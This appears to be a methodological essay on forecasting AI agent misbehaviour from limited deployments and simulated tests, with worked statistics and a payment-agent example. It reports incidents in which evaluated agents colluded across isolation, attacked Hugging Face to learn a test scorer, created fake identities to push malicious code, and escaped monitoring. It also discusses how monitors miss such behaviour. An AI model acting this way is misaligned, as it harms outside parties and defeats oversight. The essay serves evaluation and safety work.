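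OpenAI gives no figures for this claim. In the same period, it also changed the training, the monitoring and what users could see of a run, and any of these could have made the model's use safer. A developer could test the claim by building evaluations from half of its incidents, training the model until it does well on them, and then checking whether the model still misbehaves in the other half. If it does, the training has fixed particular incidents without changing the tendency behind them.

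Replaying incidents can also make a model look as if it has improved when it hasn't. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs in a certain situation, and the tester replays only the runs that went wrong. Even if the model hasn't changed, about 80% of the replays will go well. The tester therefore has to replay the same incidents with the old model too and compare the results.

OpenAI's check of its new monitoring avoids part of this problem. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and checked whether the safeguards caught any misaligned actions the model took in the replay. They caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses low severity. One missed command would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out. For a forecast, the attempt matters more than the outcome, because a similar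 command might succeed next time.

### Tests that became deployments

In July 2026, two safety tests turned into unplanned deployments. The larger, the attack on Hugging Face, began as an OpenAI evaluation of hacking ability. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 then took part in the attack, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend for production.

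OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls this a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, long runs and messages from other agents. The company had some evidence of each beforehand. The test's creators estimated that 30–40% of its tasks were impossible, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join these discussions. In late May, a team at OpenAI had noticed agents communicating.

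A test plan for isolated agents gives zero probability to agents recruiting one another, so more tests of single agents would not have revealed this situation. Over 90% of the 533 agents that were already in contact with one another before the attack joined it, so the messages clearly made a difference. Some agents refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

The misbehaviour rate also depended heavily on the software and instructions around the model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the tendency to attack infrastructure during these tasks can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's instructions and software. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often ChatGPT would attack infrastructure. Likewise, a reassuring test of ChatGPT would have been weak evidence about OpenAI's own research runs, which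 lacked those protections.

The other unplanned deployment took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which the researchers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to win approval for it. A human reviewer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

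| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The models differed widely, which the overall share of 8% doesn't show. Even the 21% is a shaky estimate, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

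AISI had given its agents internet access to download tools and did not expect them to approach real people. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough. OpenAI similarly expected its agents to stay isolated. In both cases, no sampling plan included the new combination of agents and access, because the planners had treated one feature of the situation as fixed. Before a limited deployment, testers should ask what the agent could reach if each restriction failed, and include some of those situations in their simulated tests.

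Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes break-ins by the company's models during security exercises partly to a failure of operational security and partly to two alignment problems, one of them motivated reasoning. Better tests could have helped, but working containment would have prevented the harm even if nobody had foreseen the behaviour.

### Who the first users are

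The first users of a new kind of access are usually employees or enthusiasts, who differ from later customers in ways that affect the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 0.5% of runs with clear instructions and 4% of runs with vague ones. If the first users are engineers who give vague instructions in 10% of their runs, and ordinary customers do so in 50% of theirs, the agent will misbehave in 0.85% of the engineers' runs and 2.25% of the customers' runs.

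Trial: 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.85%

Wider release: 0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 4% = 2.25%

Testers could correct this estimate by reweighting if they had recorded how clear the instructions were, but not for tasks that only customers bring.

The bias can also make an agent look worse than it will be. Delaney and colleagues note that models inside AI companies often have access to sensitive systems such as training infrastructure, and that staff may use versions without the usual safety filters. An employee's agent therefore has more opportunities to do damage than a customer's. Evaluators can't assume that the rate in the trial is either a lower or an upper limit on the later rate.

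A company can reduce the bias by inviting a random sample of its customers instead of asking for volunteers. Some will decline, but the company can at least compare them with those who accept. It should also rely more on records of what the agent did than on what staff remember. Even for the simpler question of how useful a model is, METR (2026) recommended that Anthropic use a bigger sample, different framing and more detailed response options in its staff surveys.

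### How monitoring changes the sample

People who know someone is watching a trial may write more careful instructions and check the agent's work more often. The agent may also behave better if it detects the monitoring. And the monitoring changes what happens after the agent misbehaves, because someone may step in before harm occurs.

Suppose an agent attempts an unauthorised payment in 10 of 1,000 runs, and a monitor stops nine of the attempts. The rate of attempts is 1% and the rate of harm is 0.1%. The 0.1% rate is the right forecast only if the monitoring stays as good after the wider release. If 1% of runs raise an alert, one person could investigate the ten alerts from 1,000 runs a day, but a million runs a day would produce 10,000 alerts.

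OpenAI's long-run monitor leaves the decision to the user, so it needs fewer reviewers as use grows. But a customer in a hurry may choose "continue" more readily than an engineer who knows why the trial exists. OpenAI's safeguards were also deliberately cautious at first, and the company has been adjusting them to interrupt people less often. It aims to do this without weakening them, but records from the first weeks still come from a slightly different system than later users will have.

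Stopping runs early also distorts the evidence about long ones, because a run stopped in its third hour can't show what would have happened in its thirtieth. If the monitor stops the most suspicious runs, those that reach the thirtieth hour will be unusually safe. The hourly risk could then appear to fall over time even if it is rising.

The monitor will miss some misbehaviour too. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others that might have gone unnoticed. Comparing the monitor with employee reports is useful, but it only tests the monitor on problems that people can see. Both the employees and the monitor might miss an agent that did poor work in ways that were hard to notice.

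### What a few hundred runs can show

If a trial of 300 runs produces no failures, the rule of three rules out failure rates above about 1%, but only if the runs are independent. Runs by the same person are usually somewhat alike, because that person brings similar tasks and writes similar instructions. Survey statisticians correct for this with a formula:

effective number of runs = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*]

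*n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number per user, and *ρ* measures how alike one user's runs are, from 0 (no more alike than runs by different people) to 1 (identical). With 20 users, 15 runs each and a *ρ* of 0.2, the 300 runs give about as much information as 79 independent ones. The limit on the failure rate then rises from 1% to about 3.8%. The company would learn more from 300 users with one run each, but they would be harder to supervise, and the company would not see how people behave once they are used to the agent.

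The same problem arises in runs where agents influence one another. Many of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack joined after reading the same messages, so their 700 decisions were not all independent.

Serious failures may be far too rare for such a trial to catch. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations raised a moderate-severity alert, many because staff were deliberately provoking the model, and no real conversation reached the highest level. If there were at least 20 million runs, at most about one in 20,000 raised a moderate alert, and a random sample of 300 would have at most about a 1.5% chance of including one.

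Anthropic's search for further break-ins suggests an even lower rate for the worst failures. The company used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that showed possible signs of internet access. The review found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe, a rate of about one per 2.3 million transcripts. A random sample of 300 of these transcripts would have about a 1 in 7,700 chance of including one of the four.

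But all four incidents came from security exercises built by the same outside partner. A small trial of those exercises would have been much more likely to reveal the problem, if anyone had known to run it. A limited deployment can therefore reveal common failures in the new kind of use, and perhaps a rare one by luck. Testers still need simulations to look for rare failures deliberately.

### Harms that nobody can afford to sample

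The main objection to limited deployment is that the company learns about a failure by letting it happen. This is tolerable when the failure is a wrong payment of $80, but not when it is the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or help with a biological weapon, because the first case could be a catastrophe.

Defenders of the staged approach reply that a company can widen access in small steps, each of which risks little and can be reversed if something goes wrong. OpenAI did this with its long-running model, and the failures it reports were minor compared with the harm the same behaviour might have done in a wide release.

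A clean record justifies only small increases in deployment size. If the next stage has ten times as many runs as the company has completed without a failure, then by the rule of three the company cannot rule out an average of up to about 30 failures in that stage, however long its clean record is. To lower that limit to one failure, the company would have to restrict the next stage to a third as many runs as it has already completed. Growing from 300 runs to a total of a million would then take 29 stages, all without a failure.

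So a company that wants to expand quickly has to limit the harm from each failure instead of relying on its record. With a $100 cap, 30 wrong payments cost at most $3,000. The reply to the objection works well for payments and anything else the company can cap, delay or undo.

A limited deployment works less well when the company can withdraw access but can't undo the effects. OpenAI quickly closed its model's public post, but other people had already seen the method in it. Six later record-setting entries in the same programming contest cited the post, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating at the time. The leak did little harm and the method was useful, but a leaked password or dangerous recipe would have been just as hard to take back. The leak also affected another developer's evaluation, since Opus 4.7 built on a discovery it had not made.

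Going back also requires someone to notice and understand the failure. On 4 July, the agents' activity at OpenAI caused an outage in the software service they were using to communicate. The security team blocked one route to wider access and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' messages. The leaders of that response didn't know how significant the communication was, although another team had seen signs of it in May. OpenAI had paused the evaluations, made a repair and resumed, as the staged approach recommends, but the repair didn't address the agents' communication, and by 8 July they were exchanging messages again.

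OpenAI's security alerts did not reveal the activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI says the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses would have alerted its staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. At the time, it monitored most of its internal coding agents this way, but not these evaluations. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That may be soon enough to stop an attack that takes days, but it would be too late to stop a payment that clears in seconds.

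Small steps can also miss dangers that appear only at a large scale. Fifty agents form 1,225 possible pairs, while 5,000 form about 12.5 million, so a hundredfold increase in agents gives them about ten thousand times as many chances to influence one another. A trial with 50 agents might never produce a group like the one that attacked Hugging Face. Small steps also wouldn't expose a model that behaves well as long as it can tell it is in a trial.

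For harms of this kind, the company needs good reason to be confident that the model is safe before the first stage, even if the only users are its own staff. Delaney and colleagues recommend that a developer write a risk report, including an argument for why the model is safe to deploy, whenever it introduces a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. They point to laws in California and New York that require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use. The first report has to rely on simulated tests, and on containment that would hold even if the model behaved much worse than it did in those tests, because the deployment hasn't produced any evidence yet.

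## Should tests for future deployments aim to be representative at all?

Testers usually try to make simulated tests resemble the planned deployment, but some researchers doubt this is the right aim when nobody knows what the deployment will contain. They would instead spread the tests across everything that might happen, or search for the situations in which the agent behaves worst.

Suppose the agent that is about to gain authority to make payments will be able to send up to $1,000 at a time, and that a person will read a summary of its payments once a week. Suppose also that its work falls into three classes.

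| Class of work | Expected share of runs | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices from regular suppliers | 90% | 0.1% |
| Invoices from new suppliers | 9% | 1% |
| Requests that conflict with the company's payment rules | 1% | 20% |

The overall misbehaviour rate is 0.38%, and more than half of it comes from the rarest class. The testers don't know these rates, and they can do at most 1,000 runs.

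### The case for mirroring use

A tester who follows Brunswik would split the runs in the same proportions as the expected use: 900, 90 and 10. The main argument for this is that a company needs failure rates to weigh expected losses against the money the agent saves, choose between models and decide how many reviewers to hire. A list of things the agent might do wrong doesn't help with any of these decisions. A determined tester can probably make any capable agent misbehave somehow, so a company that refused to release an agent with any known failure would release nothing.

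Effects found with hand-picked materials can also disappear with other materials. *On effects that do occur versus effects that can be made to* (2023) describes a 2009 experiment by Song and Schwarz, in which people rated invented food additives as more harmful if their names were hard to pronounce. Bahník and Vranka got the same result in 2017 with the same ten names, but not with 50 new names that they generated by a standard procedure. A tester who writes ten dramatic payment scenarios could likewise mistake an effect of those scenarios for one that holds across payment scenarios in general.

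Hogarth (2005), in *The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics*, describes an artificial task that he thinks misled researchers for years. Early memory researchers had people learn lists of nonsense syllables. Outside the laboratory, people remember a story largely through its meaning, and the syllables had none. Hogarth compares an experiment to a globe, which is a good model of the earth for studying its shape but a poor one for studying its climates.

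However, a tester can mirror a future deployment only by guessing what it will contain. The payment tester also spent only ten runs on the class that causes most of the bad behaviour. The agent has an 11% chance of behaving well in all ten, in which case the tester would probably report a rate of about 0.2%.

### The case for covering the possibilities

*Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) distinguishes samples that reflect a population, by matching its proportions, from samples that cover it, by including its full variety in whatever proportions.

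They compared the two on US census data by training models to predict people's incomes in California. One training sample reflected the state's mix of age, sex and race, and the other, the covering sample, deliberately included more people with unusual characteristics. The covering model's squared error was about 5% higher on other Californians. But when they applied both models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the covering model did better in 41 of the 50.

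This suggests that coverage helps when conditions change, but the samples were used to train a model, not to test one. If the payment tester ran a third of the tests in each class and didn't weight the results, they would report a misbehaviour rate of about 7%, 18 times the real rate.

The table compares the two ways of splitting the 1,000 runs. After weighting by the true shares, the last two columns give the standard error, which is roughly the typical size of the error due to chance.

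| Conflicting requests as a share of use | True overall rate | Error if the runs mirror the forecast | Error if each class gets a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as forecast | 0.38% | 0.18 points | 0.16 points |
| 5% | 1.18% | 0.65 points | 0.19 points |

The equal split does about as well as the mirroring split if the forecast is right, and much better if conflicting requests turn out to be common. But if the agent misbehaved equally often in every class, the equal split's error would be about 1.6 times as large, because it uses only a third of the runs to test 90% of the work.

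In *Representation in AI Evaluations*, Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023) argue that tests of AI systems should aim for coverage, exposing as many failures as possible before release, even if the test's proportions don't match the population. For example, a system might be built to detect hate speech in Portuguese anywhere in the world. A random sample of Portuguese posts would be mostly Brazilian, so it might not reveal failures in Angola or Mozambique. They also point out that giving a few examples more weight can't supply the variety they lack. Giving more weight to the payment tester's ten conflicting requests would have the same limitation, since all ten might be about late invoices.

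Testers still need to decide what to cover. Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) propose a systematic way to do this in *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*. They note that a century of experiments on whether groups outperform individuals has produced conflicting results, which nobody can reconcile because each team chose its own tasks, group sizes and incentives. They suggest listing every feature that might matter and treating each possible experiment as a point in a "design space" with one dimension for each feature.

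Such a space quickly becomes too large to test completely. Twenty yes-or-no features give over a million combinations, and thirty give over a billion. Researchers can run a few randomly chosen experiments and fit a statistical model that predicts the results of all the others. They then use the model to choose the most informative experiments to run next, and correct it when its predictions are wrong.

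For the payment agent, the features might include the size of the payment, who asked for it, and whether anyone reads the summary. If two large sets of tests match on every listed feature but give clearly different misbehaviour rates, the list is probably missing something important. Two teams may also use the same label for different things, as Eugene Vaynberg and three other philosophers warn in a commentary printed with the article by Almaatouq and colleagues. One developer might record "human oversight" when a person approves every payment, and another when a person skims a weekly email.

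Some of Brunswik's followers objected that many points in a design space will be situations that rarely or never occur, and that researchers would have no way to tell which. Almaatouq and colleagues replied that studying conditions that are rare or don't yet exist is an equally legitimate aim. They added that a design space helps answer a common criticism of Brunswik's method, which is that researchers struggle to define the population of situations they are sampling.

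The reply is convincing for a deployment that doesn't exist yet, since none of its situations has occurred. But the objection still matters when the tester needs an overall rate. A design space for the payment agent would include $1,000 payments at midnight with five managers watching, without indicating how rare those would be. Testers can use the space to decide which classes to test, but they need a forecast to weight them.

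### Searching for the worst case

A tester who distrusts every forecast could look only for the situation in which the agent behaves worst. The overall rate is a weighted average of the rates in all situations, so

overall misbehaviour rate ≤ highest misbehaviour rate in any situation

This is true however customers use the agent. If testers knew the highest rate, they could bound the overall rate without forecasting use, which is a strong argument for worst-case testing when the shares are unknown.

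In practice, a search finds only the worst situation that the testers thought to try. If one payment request makes the agent misbehave in 60% of many runs, the highest rate is probably at least close to 60%. But if no request gets above 1%, a worse one may still exist. The limit that the worst case puts on the overall rate can also be too loose to be useful. A worst case of 60% is consistent with the agent's overall rate of 0.38%, but also with a rate a hundred times higher.

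A search can still show that a failure is possible. The psychologist Douglas Mook defended artificial experiments on similar grounds in 1983, arguing that experimenters often don't intend to generalise to the real world, and that an artificial finding can be interesting because it shows what can happen, even if it rarely does. *On effects that do occur versus effects that can be made to* gives Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience as an example. People are rarely asked to give strangers electric shocks, but Milgram wanted to know whether fairly minor social pressure could have serious consequences, and his studies showed that it could.

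Mook also thought that artificial conditions can strengthen a finding, as when an effect appears in a setting that should prevent it. For example, if the agent makes a forbidden payment while a simulated manager is watching, it may well do so more often when nobody is watching. But this reasoning assumes that the tester knows whether the artificial conditions make the behaviour more or less likely. In Anthropic's rebuilt security incidents, the models misbehaved more when they believed that something about the situation was fake, so the simulation may have increased the misbehaviour.

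*On effects that do occur versus effects that can be made to* accepts Mook's defence but criticises social psychologists for rarely checking whether their effects matter in everyday life. Drug researchers, by contrast, screen thousands of molecules and then eliminate more than 99% of them in later tests. A company should also follow up the failures it finds in simulation, but it shouldn't dismiss a dangerous one merely because most of them turn out not to matter in deployment. The time lost investigating a failure that would never have happened is small compared with the money a company could lose by ignoring a real one.

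### Matching the test to the claim

Testers can use each of these designs for a different purpose, because each supports a different claim. The table shows three claims a company might make about the payment agent. "Specification S" is the agent's deployment specification, including the $1,000 limit, the weekly summary and the expected share of each class.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The agent can make a forbidden payment | One confirmed case |
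| It does so in 0.38% of runs under specification S | Enough runs in each class, weighted by the shares in S |
| It will do so in 0.38% of runs after release | The same runs, and a forecast of how customers will use the agent |

A search is the right design for the first claim, and no number of clean runs elsewhere will refute that claim. Someone still has to check that the agent could do the same thing in the deployment. For example, a simulated $50,000 payment would be irrelevant if the company's software blocks payments over $1,000.

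Estimating a rate under a specification requires a sample of every class it includes. Testers can use a search to find which classes they need, but they should then write or draw new situations for each one. Suppose they find a conflicting request that makes the agent misbehave in 60% of runs and use only that request to represent its class. They would report an overall rate of 0.78%, about twice the true figure, because they picked the request for its bad results.

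Aeronautical engineers also make conditional predictions when they test small models in wind tunnels. Hammond and Lang (2022), in *Confronting Inductive Inference (at last)*, a draft that Hammond left unfinished at his death, explain that engineers use the Reynolds number to describe how air will flow around an aircraft:

Re = *ρVL* ÷ *μ*

Here *ρ* is the density of the air, *V* the speed, *L* a length such as the wing's width, and *μ* the viscosity of the air. If a model is a tenth of the real size, engineers can match the real Reynolds number by making the same air flow ten times as fast. Hammond and Lang say the number gives engineers a definite target, so they can check later whether they inferred correctly. Psychologists have no such target when they generalise from an experiment to the outside world.

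With a deployment specification, AI testers can later pick out the real runs that met it and compare their rates with the test results. But matching a specification is much weaker evidence of similar behaviour than matching a Reynolds number is of similar flow, because nobody has shown that an agent will behave the same way in two deployments that match on a written list of features.

Predicting what will happen after release also depends on how many runs meet each specification. Suppose the agent misbehaves in 0.38% of runs when someone reads the weekly summary and in 2% when nobody does. One forecaster expects nobody to read it in 10% of runs, and another expects 60%. The first predicts an overall rate of 0.54% and the second 1.35%, using the same test results. More tests of the agent can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what customers will do.

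### What a report of the results should contain

Researchers often leave out the information that readers need to judge such claims. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard surveyed 108 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference. In about 9% of them, the authors claimed without justification that their data were representative. Hogarth similarly criticises research on decision-making for failing to specify which real conditions its artificial tasks are supposed to represent, though he doesn't object to artificial tasks as such.

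Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard recommend that anyone who publishes a dataset state its purpose, the target population, the sampling method and any known limitations. A report on a future deployment should go further, because readers can't yet compare the sample with the real thing. For the payment agent, it might contain the following:

- **The deployment specification.** The agent pays invoices of up to $1,000 for small companies, in runs of less than an hour. It has access to email and one bank account, and a person reads a summary of its payments each week.
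- **The source of the weights.** The shares for regular and new suppliers come from a year of draft payments. The share for conflicting requests is a guess by three finance managers, who said 0.5%, 1% and 5%. The overall rate is therefore between about 0.28% and 1.18%, before allowing for chance.
- **The strata left untested.** The testers ran no refunds, no payments in foreign currencies and no requests from other agents. The report gives the expected share of each, so that readers don't assume it is zero.
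- **The changes that would void the result.** These include a higher payment limit, a new version of the model, access to another tool, runs of more than an hour, or a month in which nobody reads the summaries.
- **A prediction to score later.** The company gives an 80% chance that the agent will attempt between 20 and 150 forbidden payments in its first 10,000 runs under the specification. The same graders will count them, including any that a monitor stops.

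The list of voiding changes excludes a change in the shares alone, such as a rise in conflicting requests from 1% to 3% of runs, because the company can reweight its results.

The report should also give a predicted share for each class of work. Then, if the overall prediction is wrong, the company can find out whether it misjudged its customers or the agent. OpenAI separated similar sources of error when it checked its ChatGPT forecasts after release.

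### Whether conditional claims are too weak

The people who decide on a release may complain that a rate "under specification S" is little use to them, because they have to say yes or no and customers may depart from the specification within a month. A developer could also use the conditions as an excuse, blaming every bad outcome on a change in the deployment.

A company can reduce the first problem by enforcing many of the conditions itself. Its software can reject payments over $1,000, stop runs after an hour and suspend the agent if nobody opens the weekly summary. The company can't force anyone to read the summary carefully, but the conditional result then applies to something much closer to what it is releasing.

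For conditions it can't enforce, the company can look for a flip point, as in the choice between two models. Suppose it will accept a misbehaviour rate of up to 1%. If new suppliers stay at 9% of runs, the overall rate passes 1% when conflicting requests reach about 4.1%. The people deciding can then ask how likely that is and watch for it after release.

The company could get some evidence beforehand from what Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard call "shadow mode", in which a system runs but nobody acts on its output. The payment agent would record what it would have paid while a person made the real payments. It would show the company how many real requests conflict with the company's rules, though people might make different requests once the agent could pay.

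To prevent excuses, the company should publish the conditions before release and afterwards report how many runs fell outside them. If a third of runs do so in the first month, readers can see that the conditions described the deployment poorly, even if the agent behaved as predicted in the other two-thirds. A single unconditional rate would rest on the same assumptions about use, but readers couldn't check them.

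The complaint is stronger when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then run the model with any permissions and no oversight. The developer can't enforce a specification, so a rate measured under a specification is weak evidence of what will happen. Broad coverage and worst-case searches are more useful in that case.

Sometimes the company doesn't need to know how often a failure would occur. If a search shows that someone can persuade the agent to empty the payroll account, that is enough reason to block the agent's access to the account, even if the request that caused the failure might never come up in real use.
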